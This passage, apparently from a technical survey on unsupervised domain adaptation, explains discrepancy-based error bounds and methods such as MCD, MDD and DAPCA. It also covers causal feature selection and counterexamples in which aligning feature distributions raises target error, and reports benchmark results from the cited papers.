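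In the Gaussian example, M_S = 1 and M_T = 4, so the discrepancy is 12Λ². The predictors Λz and −Λz attain it, because their squared disagreement, 4Λ²z², averages 4Λ² in the source and 16Λ² in the target. A linear domain classifier trained with a convex loss cannot distinguish these domains, so it can miss a difference that matters even for a linear predictor.

Appending a constant feature of 1 to z allows an intercept. The second-moment matrix then also contains the means, and the discrepancy is zero exactly when the means and covariances both agree. The MMD with the kernel (1 + a·b)² is zero under the same condition. CORAL's covariance penalty and deep domain confusion's penalty on the means would together be enough to enforce this condition, but neither is enough alone.

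No other difference between the distributions affects the formula. A fair coin flip between −2 and 2 has the same mean and variance as the target features in the example, so the two distributions are interchangeable for linear regression. Mansour and colleagues note that their discrepancy can be zero for unequal distributions even when the predictors are bounded linear functions. This helps adaptation because the encoder doesn't have to remove differences that cannot affect the predictor.

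### What a zero discrepancy is worth

The usual derivation of the error bound fails for squared loss, which violates the triangle inequality. Going from 0 to 2 directly costs 4, while going by way of 1 costs 1 + 1 = 2. Mansour and colleagues therefore prove a different guarantee for ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights with a strength r. It compares the model trained on labelled source data with the model that the same method would have produced from labelled target data. For any input and label, the squared losses of these two models differ by at most

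(2κB/r) · (κδ + √(κ²δ² + 4r · disc)),

where κ is the greatest length of a feature vector, B limits the size of labels and predictions, and δ is the root-mean-square difference between the correct source and target labels on the source examples. This version assumes that a linear function gives the correct target labels. If disc and δ are both zero, the two models are identical.

Suppose the labels are w₀·z in both domains. Ridge regression uses only two averages from the data: M, which is the average of zzᵀ, and the average of z times the label, which equals Mw₀. If M is the same in both domains, ridge regression therefore gives the same solution in both.

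The assumption about the labels is essential, as an experiment by Mansour and colleagues shows. They used two-dimensional inputs with covariance 2I, centred at (√2, √2) in the source and (−√2, −√2) in the target. The label was (1 − |x₁|) + (1 − |x₂|) in both domains. For linear functions without an intercept, the discrepancy is zero, because reversing the sign of x leaves xxᵀ unchanged. But both weights of the best such function are about −0.53 in the source and +0.53 in the target. The labelling rule isn't linear, so its best linear approximation depends on where the data lies.

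With an intercept, the different means make the discrepancy positive. Mansour and colleagues, whose model presumably had an intercept, tried to reduce the discrepancy by reweighting the source examples. Choosing weights that minimise the largest eigenvalue is a convex problem, so standard solvers can find the global optimum. With several thousand points in 16 dimensions, this took about 15 seconds and helped ridge regression select a better predictor for the target. In *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (2014), Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina later dropped the restriction to fixed weights and obtained better bounds and experimental results.

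The same quantity is less convenient as a training penalty for a network. *Private Domain Adaptation from a Public Source* notes that the largest eigenvalue is not differentiable where the two largest eigenvalues are equal, and uses a smooth approximation instead.

### Linear classification is harder

A linear classifier applies a threshold to w·z, so the regions where it predicts each class are half-spaces. Matching two moments no longer suffices, because two distributions can share those moments and still give different probabilities to a half-space. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions that give the same probability to every half-space are identical. The half-space probabilities in a direction w determine the distribution of w·z, and the distributions of w·z in all directions determine the distribution of z.

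In the earlier example of cows and camels, the domain classifier failed to separate the domains because H contained only four predictors. If H contained all linear classifiers, one could select only the cow-shaped animals on grass, which make up half the source and none of the target. Logistic regression still wouldn't find that classifier, because the average shape and average background are the same in both domains. Finding the half-space with the largest gap between the domains would again require minimising classification errors directly, which is intractable.

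Linearity alone therefore doesn't make the guarantee easy to obtain. Squared loss reduces the problem to an eigenvalue, but classification error does not.

Linear predictors are less sensitive than nonlinear ones to some differences between source and target. Suppose the source features are 100 independent standard normal variables, and the target features are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 10. The means and second-moment matrices agree, and the two distributions' probabilities for any half-space differ by at most about 0.001. But every target vector has length exactly 10, and practically no source vector does. A nonlinear predictor that depends on length could therefore be right throughout the source and wrong throughout the target.

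### Maximum classifier discrepancy

For nonlinear predictors, one can approximate the worst pair by training two predictors to disagree. Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, did this with two classifiers, F₁ and F₂, on top of one encoder. The method (MCD) has no separate domain classifier. For K classes, it measures disagreement by the average absolute difference between the two sets of class probabilities:

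d(p₁, p₂) = (1/K) Σₖ |p₁ₖ − p₂ₖ|.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Train the encoder and both classifiers on the source labels.
2. Hold the encoder fixed. Train the classifiers to minimise the source loss minus their average disagreement on target examples.
3. Hold the classifiers fixed. Train the encoder to minimise their disagreement on target examples, repeating this update n times on the same batch.

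The second step searches for target examples whose classification the source labels do not determine. In the Gaussian example, two flexible classifiers might agree when z is between −2 and 2 and disagree everywhere else. They would then disagree on 4.6% of source examples but 31.7% of target examples. The third step would move the target features towards values that are common in the source.

Saito and colleagues derive the method from the divergence over pairs of predictors, d_HΔH. They assume that two classifiers with low source error rarely disagree in the source, so the gap is roughly their disagreement in the target. Restricting the search to such classifiers is reasonable if e* is small, because the pair that matters in the proof is the trained predictor h and the best joint predictor h*, and both then have low source error. Saito and colleagues report that accuracy dropped significantly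 without the source loss in the second step.

Their paper also states a theorem in which d_H is an upper bound on d_HΔH. This inequality is the wrong way round, as the Gaussian example shows, where ½ d_H is 0.16 and ½ d_HΔH is 0.32 for threshold predictors. The error doesn't affect the MCD algorithm, which targets d_HΔH, but it does affect the paper's claim that earlier methods minimise an upper bound on d_HΔH.

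The table gives results for n = 4. The VisDA column uses a 101-layer ResNet.

| Method | SVHN → MNIST | USPS → MNIST | Synthetic → real traffic signs | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 67.1% | 63.4% | 85.1% | 52.4% |
| MMD | 71.1% | not reported | 91.1% | 61.1% |
| DANN | 71.1% | 73.0% | 88.7% | 57.4% |
| MCD | 96.2% | 94.1% | 94.4% | 71.9% |

The MMD and DANN figures for digits and signs come from earlier studies, and MCD had the advantage of batch normalisation in every layer. On SVHN to MNIST, its source-only baseline was 12 points above the one in Ganin and colleagues' paper, but this gap is much smaller than MCD's 25-point lead over DANN.

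On VisDA, DANN and MMD both did worse than the source-only baseline on cars and plants, whereas MCD with n = 4 improved every class. MCD's accuracy there varied modestly with n, from 69.7% to 71.9%. MCD also improved pixel-by-pixel labelling of street scenes in transfer from a computer game to real streets, raising a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions from 22.2 to 39.7, compared with 32.8 for DANN.

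### Margin disparity discrepancy

The bound has to hold for the predictor that training produces, so there is no need to search over every pair. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, fix the predictor h and search only over its opponent h′. Their disparity discrepancy is

d_h(S, T) = max over h′ in H of [e_T(h′, h) − e_S(h′, h)].

The best joint predictor h* is one of the candidates for h′, so the earlier derivation gives

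e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + d_h(S, T) + e*.

This bound is never looser than the one with ½ d_HΔH, and it can be much tighter. In the Gaussian example with threshold predictors, if h is "1 if z is above 0", the worst opponent gives a gap of 0.16, half of the 0.32 given by the worst pair.

Neural networks output scores rather than labels, so Zhang and colleagues also define a version with margins. The margin of a scoring function f at a label y is half the difference between its score for y and its highest score for any other class. The margin loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least ρ, and falls linearly in between. The margin disparity discrepancy (MDD) replaces disagreement with the margin loss of the opponent f′, measured against the labels that f predicts. The bound has the same form, but uses margin losses in the source error and in e*.

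The margin loss is flat over large regions, so its gradient often vanishes, and the practical algorithm uses a cross-entropy loss instead. Let s(z) be the probability that f′ gives to the class that f predicts. The opponent maximises

γ · (average of log s(z) over source) + (average of log(1 − s(z)) over target),

where γ = exp(ρ). It learns to agree with the main predictor on source examples and to disagree on target examples. Each training step does three things:

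- It trains the encoder and the main predictor on source labels.
- It trains the opponent on the expression above.
- It passes the opponent's gradient through a gradient reversal layer to the encoder, which learns to make such selective disagreement impossible.

The main predictor gets no gradient from the discrepancy, because the class it predicts changes in jumps.

If f′ could be any function, its best response would be

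s(z) = γp_S(z) / (γp_S(z) + p_T(z)).

In the two-class Gaussian example with γ = 4, s(z) is 0.89 at z = 0 and 0.21 at z = 3. The opponent outputs the same class as the predictor when z is within 2.35 of zero and the other class beyond that. With γ = 1, the switch would come at 1.36, where the densities cross. Unlike linear logistic regression, such an opponent can detect the difference in variance. Once the feature distributions match, s(z) is γ/(1 + γ) everywhere, which is 0.8 for γ = 4.

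Zhang and colleagues compared MDD with earlier methods using a 50-layer ResNet. CDAN is an adversary that takes the predicted classes into account.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 76.1% | 46.1% | not reported |
| DAN | 80.4% | 56.3% | not reported |
| DANN | 82.2% | 57.6% | not reported |
| MCD | 86.5% | not reported | 69.2% |
| CDAN | 87.7% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
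| MDD | 88.9% | 68.1% | 74.6% |

MDD's lead over CDAN is between 1.2 and 4.6 points. Its larger lead over DANN on Office-Home is less reliable, since later work got much better results from DANN on some of the same tasks. Margins account for only a small part of MDD's accuracy on Office-31. MDD scored 87.6% with γ = 1, which sets no target margin, and peaked at 88.9% with γ = 4. In theory, a larger γ generally improves generalisation, but in practice a large value can make gradients explode.

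### What remains without a guarantee

MCD and MDD bring the training objective closer to the theory, but neither guarantees a low target error. The bound depends on the largest value that any opponent can reach. Gradient ascent on a neural network gives the value reached by one opponent, and a different starting point or longer training might give a larger one. For linear regression, by contrast, the eigenvalue is the exact maximum for the given samples.

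When Zhang and colleagues trained the opponent on the DSLR to Amazon task without training the encoder against it, the measured MDD soon reached 1, its highest possible value. The opponent could therefore match the predictor on the source and contradict it on the target almost everywhere. With this term at 1, the bound is uninformative, because no error exceeds 1. In full training, the measured MDD was lower and target accuracy was higher with larger γ. But this MDD was measured with the opponent that the encoder had trained against, and a newly trained opponent might still find a difference.

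The bound, which Zhang and colleagues describe as more informative than earlier ones, is also far too loose at realistic sample sizes. One of its terms is 2k²/ρ times the Rademacher complexity of the scoring functions, where k is the number of classes. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and it usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. Office-Home has 65 classes, and γ = 4 corresponds to ρ = 1.39, so the multiplier is about 6,100. Even if the complexity were as low as 1/√n, this term alone would stay above 1 until the source had 37 million labelled images, and the whole dataset has fewer than 16,000.

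A linear last layer does not restore the full guarantee if a nonlinear encoder produces its features. The formula for linear regression is exact once the encoder is fixed, and one can check its value on fresh unlabelled examples from both domains. But finding the encoder with the lowest discrepancy is not a convex problem, so training may stop at a poor solution. Shrinking the features lowers the closed-form penalties but not this discrepancy, because Λ² has to rise to keep the predictions unchanged. The encoder can still raise e* undetected.

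Making the encoder linear as well removes some of these difficulties. In *Domain Adaptation Principal Component Analysis*, Mirkes, Stasenko and colleagues (2022) proposed a linear method as a simple alternative to adversarial networks, which they describe as needing a lot of data and being difficult to train. The method looks for a projection that separates source points from different classes, brings together source points from the same class, and moves each target point towards its nearest source points. For a fixed set of neighbours, an eigenvalue calculation gives the best projection. The method then finds the new neighbours and repeats. It is guaranteed to converge, and usually does so after a few rounds. Convergence does not guarantee a low target error, because a target point's nearest source neighbours may belong to the wrong class.

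## Can one see what an aligned representation keeps and discards?

Domain adaptation principal component analysis (DAPCA), the linear method of Mirkes and colleagues, is guaranteed to converge, and each feature it produces is a weighted sum of the inputs. Anyone can therefore look up how much each input counts toward a feature, which isn't possible with a neural encoder.

### Reading a linear model

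Suppose a hospital predicts a patient's length of stay in days as 1 + 0.05 × age + 2 × admissions in the past year. Patients at a second hospital are older but have had fewer admissions.

| Input | Weight | Source average | Target average | Effect on average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 0.05 | 50 | 70 | +1.0 days |
| Admissions | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 days |

The average prediction rises by 0.6 days, from 5.5 to 6.1. The two effects add up exactly to this change because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Computing them requires no target labels. They also put the inputs on a common scale, so 20 years and 0.2 admissions, which are hard to compare directly, become 1 day and 0.4 days.

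Suppose alignment requires a linear feature to have the same average in both hospitals, and the feature keeps its weight of 2 on admissions. Its weight on age would then have to fall to 0.02, less than half its original value, so that 0.02 × 20 cancels 2 × 0.2. A doctor could see this change and object that older patients do stay longer.

The split is exact only for the average of a linear prediction. The spread of the predictions also depends on the covariance between age and admissions, which belongs to neither input alone. If a model multiplies two inputs, even the average has no unique split. For example, if one input goes from 1 to 2 and the other from 1 to 3, their product rises by 5, from 1 to 6. Changing the first input first attributes 1 point of that rise to the first input and 4 to the second. Changing the second input first attributes 3 points to the first input and 2 to the second.

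### Why a learned encoder is harder to read

A neural encoder contains many such interactions. It computes each feature from thousands of pixels or words, and nothing in the training objective ties a feature to any one property of the input. Rotating the feature space preserves the distances between points, so it doesn't change an MMD with a Gaussian kernel. It doesn't change Deep CORAL's penalty either, and the predictor can undo the rotation with its own weights. But each coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones, so any meaning someone had found for a coordinate no longer applies.

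Encoders can also score equally well while keeping quite different information. In the earlier example of cows and camels, one encoder could keep only the animal's shape and another only the background. Both would allow perfect source predictions and have zero discrepancy, but the target error would be 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) includes an experiment with a similar conflict in photographs of faces. The task is to detect smiling, and the correlation between smiling and a slightly open mouth reverses between the last source domain and the target. The researchers could set this up because the photographs come with named attributes, but a learned feature that tracked the mouth would have no label identifying it.

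### What a plot can hide

Many papers offer a two-dimensional plot as evidence of alignment. The usual method, t-SNE, places points on a plane so that close neighbours in the feature space stay close. Ouyang and Key drew such plots for the artificial problem in which they shifted or removed one of two inputs. Training and test points were clearly separate for the ordinary network, more mixed for all the networks with an MMD penalty, and most mixed for a hybrid method, which also had the lowest error (0.33, compared with 17.7 for the ordinary network).

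The plots and the errors agreed in that case, but they can disagree. Suppose source features are −1 for class A and +1 for class B, and target features are the reverse. A plot coloured by domain would show perfect overlap, yet a predictor trained on the source would get every target example wrong. Colouring the target points by class would reveal the problem, but that requires target labels.

A plot can also hide a difference between the domains. Suppose 100 features are independent standard normal variables in both domains, and another feature is always 0 in the source and 1 in the target. The squared distance between two points averages 200 within a domain and 201 across domains, with a standard deviation of 28 across pairs. The domain therefore has almost no effect on which points are neighbours in the full space, so t-SNE would mix the two domains, even though a classifier that used only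 the last feature would separate them perfectly.

### When the domain classifier is at chance

Another common check is the accuracy of the domain classifier during adversarial training. If it falls to 50%, the encoder seems to have removed all information about the domain. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that this check can be badly misleading. They used the same gradient reversal layer as a DANN, but to hide an author's race, gender or age rather than a domain.

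Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was a recurrent network that read tweets. Its main task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The sentiment labels came from emojis, which they removed from the tweets. They balanced the data so that guessing would score 50% on every task and attribute. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its features, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same training data.

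| Main task | Hidden attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary scored about 50% in every case. On the first task, it scored 49.0%, while the new classifier scored 56.0% with the same encoder. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier scored 59.7%. On the second task, the adversary's 50% would correspond to a proxy distance of 0, while the new classifier's 63.1% corresponds to 0.52. The distance without adversarial training was 0.86, so the training did remove some information.

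Overfitting is unlikely to explain the gap, because new classifiers recovered the attribute even from the tweets the encoder was trained on, with accuracies of 58.1% to 64.3% on a held-out tenth of those tweets. More likely, the encoder learns to defeat one particular classifier, whose weights always lag slightly behind the changing features, whereas a new classifier learns from features that are fixed.

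Stronger adversaries helped only partly. Elazar and Goldberg tried up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, larger values of λ, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the leak on the first task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the model could not learn the main task. With λ set to 5, sentiment prediction was no better than guessing. Restarting the adversary at intervals did not help, and no single setting was best for every task.

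They advise testing with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data. For domain adaptation, this means freezing the encoder, training new domain classifiers and measuring their accuracy on held-out examples. Using several kinds of classifier is safer, because a linear one can miss domain information whenever the domains' average features match, as the LEACE theorem shows. Even then, the test measures only what the features still reveal about the domain, not which information about the labels the encoder has discarded.

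### Methods that stay readable

DAPCA avoids some of these difficulties by restricting itself to projections. Mirkes and colleagues choose the projection P that maximises

½ Σ Wᵢⱼ ‖P(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²

over all pairs of points. The weight Wᵢⱼ is positive for pairs that the projection should spread apart and negative for pairs it should bring together.

Mirkes and colleagues tried DAPCA on 65,667 lung cells from three patients, describing each cell by the activity of 10,000 genes. A biologist can in principle interpret each component because its weights belong to named genes, though there are 10,000 weights to read. To check the alignment, they trained a new classifier to guess a cell's patient from its 20 nearest neighbours. The classifier was less accurate after DAPCA than after ordinary principal component analysis. DAPCA mixed the patients almost perfectly for the cells that line blood vessels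 but less well for connective tissue. When they analysed the connective tissue separately, one of its four groups of cells stayed apart, and they suggest that this group may exist only in the first patient. An adversary that forced complete overlap would have hidden it. However, a nearest-neighbour test relies on distances, so it can miss the same differences that a t-SNE plot misses.

DAPCA is transparent only when its input features have names. For digits, Mirkes and colleagues applied it to the last layer of a convolutional network, so the components were weighted sums of unnamed features. The accuracy was also much lower than DANN's.

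| Task | Share of gap closed, DAPCA | Share of gap closed, DANN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 8% | 79% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 23% | 57% |

In the results of Ganin and colleagues, DANN closed 56% and 43% of the gap between a source-only network and one trained on target labels, so its lead over DAPCA depends partly on the implementation. Mirkes and colleagues attribute the lead to DANN training its convolutional layers on images from both domains, whereas DAPCA can only rearrange features learned from the source. DAPCA took minutes on an ordinary processor, while DANN took tens of hours.

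Ouyang and Key's masking method also keeps the named variables. It trains a network to hide individual values in the source data until the pattern of missing values matches the target. In their bicycle rental data, the source ran from March to November and the target from December to March. As one would hope, the method hid the month less often for March, the only month in both sets. Its typical error was 106.1 rentals, about the same as the deep adaptation network's. The hybrid method, which also aligns learned features, reduced the error to 98.7 but is only partly readable.

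### The direction of cause and effect

We can read a model without knowing which inputs it should use. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, studied this problem for domain-invariant projection, which looks for a linear combination of inputs that predicts the source labels and has the same distribution in both domains. They assumed linear structural causal models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise.

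Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and suppose the average of x₂ is 2 higher in the target. In one version, the label causes both inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and each input equals the label plus noise. In the other version, the inputs cause the label, which equals x₁ + x₂ plus noise. All the independent quantities have variance 1. Matching the distributions means dropping x₂ in both versions, which gives these mean squared errors in the target:

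| | Source-only model | Matched model |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes inputs | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Inputs cause label | 1 | 6 |

The input averages change in the same way in both versions. In the first, x₂ has become unreliable, so dropping it helps. In the second, the rise in x₂ raises the label, so dropping x₂ discards information the model needs.

Chen and Bühlmann proved that domain-invariant projection has low error on the target data when the label causes the inputs and the label distribution does not change. It fails to beat a model trained only on source data when the label distribution changes, when the inputs cause the label, or when some inputs are causes and others are effects. They conclude that success depends on knowing such facts about how the data arose.

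### Choosing stable inputs

An alternative to matching distributions is to look for a set of inputs whose relation to the label stays the same across domains. Direct causes of the label are natural candidates. With several labelled source domains, invariant causal prediction tests every subset of inputs for this stability and keeps the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

The resulting list of inputs is easy to read but may be very short. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) applies a version of this method to the survival times of hospital patients, grouping them by their number of other illnesses. When all the inputs were in the model, every one except race was a statistically significant predictor, but the method kept only age and cancer. Other ways of choosing causal inputs can be just as restrictive. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete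 cohorts* (2026) uses a graph of causal links covering several medical datasets to select three inputs. These explained 52% of the variance in length of stay in one dataset, where a model with all the inputs explained 76%, and 21% in another. However, *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) restricts simple rule-based classifiers to stable inputs and finds them only slightly less accurate than unrestricted ones.

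Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out when the loss is worth it. In their example, the label is the sum of two causes plus noise, and each of two symptoms is the label plus noise. In the target, the averages of both causes rise by t, and t is also added directly to the first symptom. The second symptom's relation to the label does not change. The errors in the target are as follows.

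| Inputs used | Formula | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Causes and second symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causes only | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using everything is best until t reaches about 1.22. Using the causes alone is never best, because the second symptom is stable and informative.

This example also shows the limits of measuring the shift one input at a time. At t = 3, the average label rises by 6. The model with all four inputs gives each a weight of 1/3, and its average prediction rises by 7.

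| Input | Rise in average | Effect on average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 3 | +1 |
| Second cause | 3 | +1 |
| First symptom | 9 | +3 |
| Second symptom | 6 | +2 |

The excess of 1 comes entirely from the first symptom's own shift. The second symptom has moved twice as far as either cause but is still safe to use, so the size of the shift does not show which input to drop. Alignment would do far worse here than any model in the table of errors, because a linear feature with the same average in both domains cannot predict any of the rise of 6. Missing that rise alone adds 36 to the mean squared error.

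Source domains may not determine the choice either. If two source domains differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction keeps only that input, and the resulting model's target error grows without limit as t increases. Kostin and colleagues therefore use a few labelled target examples to choose among models trained on different subsets. They first reject models that differ too much from one trained on target labels alone, then drop any that are too far from a weighted combination of the remaining models.

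When one of two candidate models is nearly ideal, the number of target labels needed to choose between them is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their target errors. Provably, no method can reliably use fewer, up to a constant factor. In the example, choosing between the full model and the best stable one takes about 40 times as many labels at t = 1.3 as at t = 3, though a wrong choice at t = 1.3 raises the target error by only 0.02. In simulations with medium shifts, four labelled examples were too few to reject the bad models, and eight gave markedly lower errors.

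Real data may contain no stable subset of inputs. In an experiment on the activity of ten genes, no subset passed the stability test across the source domains, so Kostin and colleagues had to consider all 512 possible subsets.

### Do causal inputs transfer better?

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, from unemployment to hospital mortality. They used published research and expert advice to sort the inputs. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes, obesity as a possible cause, and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of inputs and tested them on a new domain, such as a different racial group, from which the models were given no training data.

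In all 16 tasks, models with every input did best in both the original and the new domain, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common label. Their accuracy dropped less than that of models with every input in only one task, hospital mortality, and only because they predicted the most common label there too. Adding effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt had identified effects.

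For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 inputs as clear causes, so the low accuracy of that narrowest set is not surprising. But the broader set, with 1,445 possible causes, did not beat the full set either. These results don't contradict the theory, which guarantees protection against the worst possible shift. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal inputs were best only when the shift was strong. Similarly, in Kostin and colleagues' example, the causes and the stable symptom together beat the full set only once t passed 1.22.

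*When Shift Happens* (2025) offers hidden confounders as an explanation. These are unmeasured variables that affect both the inputs and the label. If local wealth affects both health and employment, a change in wealth between domains can alter the relation between the two. An extra input that reflects wealth then helps, even if it causes neither health nor employment. In *When Shifts Happen*, a presentation of this work, Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues report that gradient-boosted trees reached 69.9% accuracy in new domains with clear causes, 76.7% with possible causes added, and 77.0% with all inputs. A neural network scored 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%, so using all inputs is not always best.

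### Is it enough to test on a few target labels?

If a model works in the target domain, it may not matter whether anyone can interpret it, and a small labelled test set can show whether it works. Twenty labels are enough to catch swapped classes, because a model that is right only 20% of the time has less than one chance in a thousand of getting more than half of them right. With 100 labels, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 1,500 labels.

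Everyday images can be labelled quickly. Chen and Bühlmann cite an estimate of half a second per image for labelling ImageNet, and at that rate 1,500 images take less than 13 minutes. Checking the labels takes longer, but testing a model requires far fewer labels than training one.

Labels are harder to get when they require an expert or when the outcome lies years ahead, and sometimes they don't exist. Ouyang and Key wanted to estimate the carbon emissions of companies that do not report them. Because these companies provide no labels, they tested instead on companies that had started to report, after hiding the values that had been missing in an earlier year. The test is sensible, but companies that start reporting may differ from those that never do.

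Mirkes and colleagues describe a check that needs no target labels. It involves predicting labels for the target data, treating them as correct, adapting back to the source, and measuring accuracy on source examples set aside at the start. In an artificial problem, this score correlated with target accuracy at about 0.75. However, the check cannot detect swapped classes, because a second swap on the way back restores the correct source labels.

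A model can also predict real labels accurately for the wrong reason, which is easier to notice when the inputs are named variables. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* describes a model that distinguished patients with an injury from those without. Each clinical measurement was only modestly informative on its own, and the model relied mainly on differences in which measurements were missing for the two groups, so it had learned how the hospital collected the data rather than who was at risk.

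## Why can perfectly matched features still give wrong predictions?

An encoder can match the two domains' feature distributions perfectly but pair each source class with the wrong target class. Zhao and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which this happens even though a simple rule applied to the original inputs classifies both domains correctly.

### A counterexample on a line

Source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input.

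| Inputs | Label | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Source, −1 to −0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Source, −0.5 to 0 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Target, 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Target, 1.5 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |

Before encoding, the rule "1 if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no mistakes in either domain. After encoding, the features are uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, so every discrepancy measure is zero. But each feature value has opposite labels in the two domains. Any prediction for that value is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a predictor's source and target errors add up to 1. Training on source labels pushes the source error to 0 and the target error to 1.

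This does not contradict the original bound, because the best joint error e* was 0 for interval rules on the inputs but is 1 for any predictor on the features.

An encoder that maps each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have worked. The target features are again uniform between 0 and 1, but now label 1 lies above 0.5 in both domains. The two encoders have the same source loss and the same discrepancy, so the objective does not favor the right one.

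Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound that replaces e* with a direct comparison of the labelling rules. If f_S and f_T are the correct rules in the two domains, then

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + min(E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|).

The last term is the probability that the two rules disagree, measured in whichever domain gives the smaller value. On the encoded features it is 1, which accounts for the failure. The theorem also needs H to contain both labelling rules, but its statement omits this condition. Suppose H contains only "always 0", and the same rule labels both domains, putting all source examples in class 0 and all target examples in class 1. All three terms are then 0, but the target error is 1.

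The new term is also hard to interpret when the domains do not overlap. On the original inputs, the threshold rules and the interval rule both fit the data, but the term is ½ if we extend each domain's threshold rule to the other domain and 0 if we use the interval rule for both.

### When the class proportions differ

In the counterexample, the two classes are equally common in both domains. If the class proportions differ between domains, matching the features causes errors however well the encoder pairs the classes. Zhao and colleagues proved this with the Jensen-Shannon distance d_JS, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They use base-2 logarithms, so the distance ranges from 0 to 1.

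Let Y be the true labels, Ŷ the predicted labels and Z the features, with subscripts for the domain. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d_JS(Ŷ_T, Y_T).

The same predictor computes Ŷ from Z in both domains. By the data-processing inequality, applying one function to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the middle term is at most d_JS(Z_S, Z_T). Each outer term is at most the square root of the error in its domain. With two classes, the share of positive predictions can differ from the true share by no more than the error, and the divergence is at most the difference in shares. This gives

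√e_S + √e_T ≥ d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T).

The square of √e_S + √e_T is at most 2(e_S + e_T). If the right side is positive, therefore,

e_S + e_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]².

In the label-shift hospital example from the first section, half the source patients and 90% of the target patients are ill. The divergence between these label distributions is 0.147. If the features match exactly, the joint error is at least half of that, or about 0.07.

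Counting gives a much higher minimum. If the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, the predictor calls the same number of patients, k, ill out of 1,000 from each. It makes at least |k − 500| mistakes at the source and at least |k − 900| at the target, for a total of at least 400. The joint error is therefore at least 0.4.

An encoder can reach this minimum by giving feature A to all 500 ill source patients and 500 of the ill target patients, and feature B to everyone else. The rule "A means ill" then makes no mistakes on source patients and 400 on target patients. The bound of 0.07 is valid but loose. For two classes with exactly matched features, the bound is never more than half the minimum found by counting.

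These minimums apply even if the original inputs reveal the illness perfectly. A predictor with no errors in either hospital needs features that differ enough between the hospitals for a good domain classifier to be right 70% of the time. An adversary that pushes the domain classifier down to 50% therefore forces the predictor to make errors in at least one hospital. Using a separate encoder for each domain, as ADDA does, doesn't prevent these errors, because the argument depends only on the features that reach the shared predictor.

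Zhao and colleagues prove a minimum for the joint error. When label proportions differ greatly, reducing both the source error and the divergence raises the lowest possible target error, but a poor model can still improve until it reaches that limit. Their conclusion that these reductions "will only increase the target error" is therefore too strong. The theorem also doesn't explain the failure on the line, where the class proportions are equal and the bound is 0 although the joint error is 1.

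In *DIRL*, a paper on training robots with simulated images, Tanwani (2020) calls the swapping of classes "cross-label matching" and treats it separately from label shift. The method resolves both with a few labelled target examples. Other methods reweight the classes or match them one at a time.

### Experiments with digits

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect in real training by running DANN on four transfer tasks between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class proportions differ. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

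This pattern fits the theory, but class proportions differ in every pair of these collections, so the four tasks cannot separate label shift from other effects of long training. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (Siry, Hémadou and colleagues, 2021) isolated the effect of class proportions by using MNIST for both domains. Each digit made up 10% of the source and between 5% and 20% of the target.

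| Method | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 99% |
| DANN | 67% |
| Associative domain adaptation | 97% |

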